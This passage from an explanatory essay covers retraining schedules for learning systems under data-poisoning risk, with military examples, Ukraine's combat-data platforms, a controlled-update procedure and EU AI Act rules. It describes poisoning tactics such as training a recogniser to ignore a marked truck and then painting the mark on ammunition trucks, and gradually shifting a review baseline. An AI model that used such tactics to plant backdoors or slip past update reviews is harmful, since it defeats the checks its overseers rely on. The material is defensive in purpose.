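With d = 1, c = 2 and no risk of poisoning, the best interval is 2 days and the average cost is 2 a day. If the risk of poisoning adds r = 6 to the cost of each retraining, the best interval is 4 days and the average cost is 4 a day. A developer who kept retraining every 2 days would have an average cost of 5 a day. The best interval grows with the square root of the total cost of a retraining, so that cost has to quadruple before the interval doubles. Even a serious risk of poisoning is therefore a reason to retrain less often, but not to stop.

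That conclusion depends on staleness getting worse forever. If its cost levels off at some maximum s per day, a frozen model never costs more than s, and freezing is cheapest whenever

$$s < \sqrt{2d(c + r)}$$

In the example with r = 6, the limit is 4. A frozen model would be better if the daily loss from its staleness could never exceed 4.

In the model, r is also a fixed loss per retraining, which would be right if an attacker got one chance each time. If the attacker plants a steady amount of data every day, more of it accumulates over a longer interval. Then r grows in proportion to T, the poisoning adds the same daily loss at any interval, and the best interval goes back to 2 days. Retraining less often would give no protection, and the developer would have to spend money on checking the data instead.

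The model leaves out several other things. Staleness can rise suddenly when an attacker discovers a trick and shares it. Planted data may stay in the training set and affect every later version. An attacker who knows the schedule can strike just after an update, when the next one is furthest away. An average also hides rare disasters, which matter more in a hospital or a war than in a spam filter.

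### The military case

Military systems face all these difficulties. Few armies have recent combat data, and those that do keep it secret. The enemy changes equipment quickly and uses deception. In 2024, for example, Russian forces began covering some tanks with large metal shells that made them look like moving sheds. A recogniser trained on earlier pictures may not identify such a tank. One that learns from its own guesses could reinforce the error by treating the tank as a new example of a shed.

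An enemy could also exploit the learning itself. An army might drive harmless trucks with a certain marking past the cameras for weeks, until the system learned to ignore trucks with that marking, and then paint it on ammunition trucks. Wooden and inflatable decoys can also introduce errors into the training data, because a drone operator who destroys one may never find out that it was fake and may label the footage as a successful strike.

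DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began the Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2018 to develop systems that keep learning after deployment. The programme produced five systems and a shared way of measuring them, described in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023). One system searched for objects in simulated homes, one flew simulated drones, one drove simulated cars and motorcycles, one explored an invented open world, and one played the strategy game StarCraft 2.

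According to Baker and colleagues, a lifelong learner must keep learning from a changing series of tasks, use what it knows to do better on other tasks, and continue indefinitely with limited memory and time. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so the programme used several measures, including how much earlier learning helps with a new task and how the system compares with one trained on a single task. The measures also showed trade-offs, such as that between learning new tasks quickly and retaining old ones.

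The programme provides useful evidence about how to evaluate such systems, but little about whether one would be safe in combat. All five worked in simulators or games, where researchers can repeat a situation and know the true outcome. The three conditions refer to irrelevant and noisy input, but not to false input from an enemy.

Ukraine is the best-documented recent example. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced plans to let allies train their software on the country's combat data, which includes millions of hours of drone footage. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* notes that most countries have nothing comparable. The same month, Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms in a secure environment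 called the Dataroom. In March, Fedorov said a platform for allies offered constantly updated datasets, with millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to a platform of this kind, Avengers AI Labs. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the platform's pictures come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. In September, Ukraine opened five million frames to up to 12 British companies, which can train models on the data but can't take it out of the protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). *Ukraine's deadly AI training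 platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the companies are to use the data to develop AI for drones.

These reports describe people annotating data and companies training models on a central platform, not drones that change their own weights in flight. This is closer to retraining on checked data than to constant learning. Keeping the data in one place lets Ukraine control who adds to it but also makes the platform a valuable target, since one corrupted batch could end up in the models of a dozen companies.

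It is much harder to judge how well the models work. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high figure, and nobody can count the targets that everyone missed. The figure also doesn't measure how often the systems mistake something else for a target. The models in the field may be out of date even if the dataset is constantly updated, and there appears to be little public information about how often developers retrain them or whether they test them on decoys.

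### Updating with controls

A developer can get much of the benefit of learning from the field without letting the field change the model directly. For a spam filter, the procedure might be as follows:

1. The filter saves suspicious messages and users' corrections but doesn't learn from them yet.
2. Analysts check a selection, and the developer trains a new version on a separate computer.
3. The developer tests it on a trusted set of messages that nobody outside could have altered.
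4. If the new version differs too much from the old one, a person finds out why before release.
5. The new version goes first to a few users, and the developer keeps the old version ready to restore.

The trusted set needs both old and recent messages, to show whether the filter has forgotten old patterns or learned new ones. It also has to be fairly large. A new version that wrongly blocked 1 in 100 legitimate messages would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of handling 300 legitimate test messages without a mistake. Even a large set would probably miss a backdoor.

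One way to limit each change is to add a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the old weights:

$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w - w_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Here w stands for the new weights, L(w) is their loss on the new data, and a larger λ keeps them closer to the old weights. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on a few messages, so counting changed decisions is probably more useful. The developer might run the old and new versions on 10,000 trusted messages and ask for a review if they disagree on more than 100.

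That limit applies to one update at a time, so fifty updates that each changed 100 different decisions could alter half of all the decisions without triggering a review, much as an attacker can slowly raise a monitor's baseline. The developer should also compare each new version with one from several months earlier. A person should review any large difference, instead of letting a program reject it automatically, because a filter ought to change a lot after a wave of new scams.

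Restoring an old version also brings back its weaknesses. If the filter had just learned to block gift-card scams, they would get through again until the developer trained a clean replacement.

All this takes time, and attackers can use the delay. For urgent threats, a developer can add a simple rule outside the model, such as blocking a file with a certain hash. The rule takes effect in minutes and is easy to delete, but an attacker can evade it by slightly changing the file. The system can also pass uncertain cases to people. When Pendlebury and colleagues let DREBIN do this, its average score rose from 0.577 to 0.717 without any retraining, but 10,283 apps then needed inspection. MaMaDroid referred 3,595 apps, and its score fell from 0.317 to 0.280, probably because its wrong predictions often had high confidence.

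No published trial seems to compare this whole procedure with freezing and constant learning under attack. The argument for it rests on evidence about its parts, mainly that a modest number of expert labels recovers most of a detector's lost performance. The procedure works less well when new labels are slow to arrive or unreliable, as they often are in war.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows all three choices but adds duties for systems that keep learning. *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that banks use to assess people's credit, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer must also eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, if a bank's model refuses loans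 to everyone from one district, the bank never learns which of them would have repaid, so the model's later training data can't correct the mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that such loops can cause distribution shift even without an attacker.

Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, security measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control deliberate data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. This requirement applies to frozen models too. The article doesn't specify which defences are sufficient.

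A system that changes significantly after approval normally needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* and Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act both make an exception for changes that a system learns in use, provided the developer determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This favours controlled updates, because a developer can describe in advance what may change and by how much, which would be much harder for an agent that writes its own skills. But according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, it is unclear how the requirements of the Act and the EU's medical device rules apply to devices that keep learning.

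None of Article 15 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could give some companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, if regulators treat retraining as a change of design.

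The Act will have little effect on the systems with the most determined opponents. Article 2(3), quoted by Verfassungsblog, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Most malware detectors probably won't count as high-risk, because according to recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.
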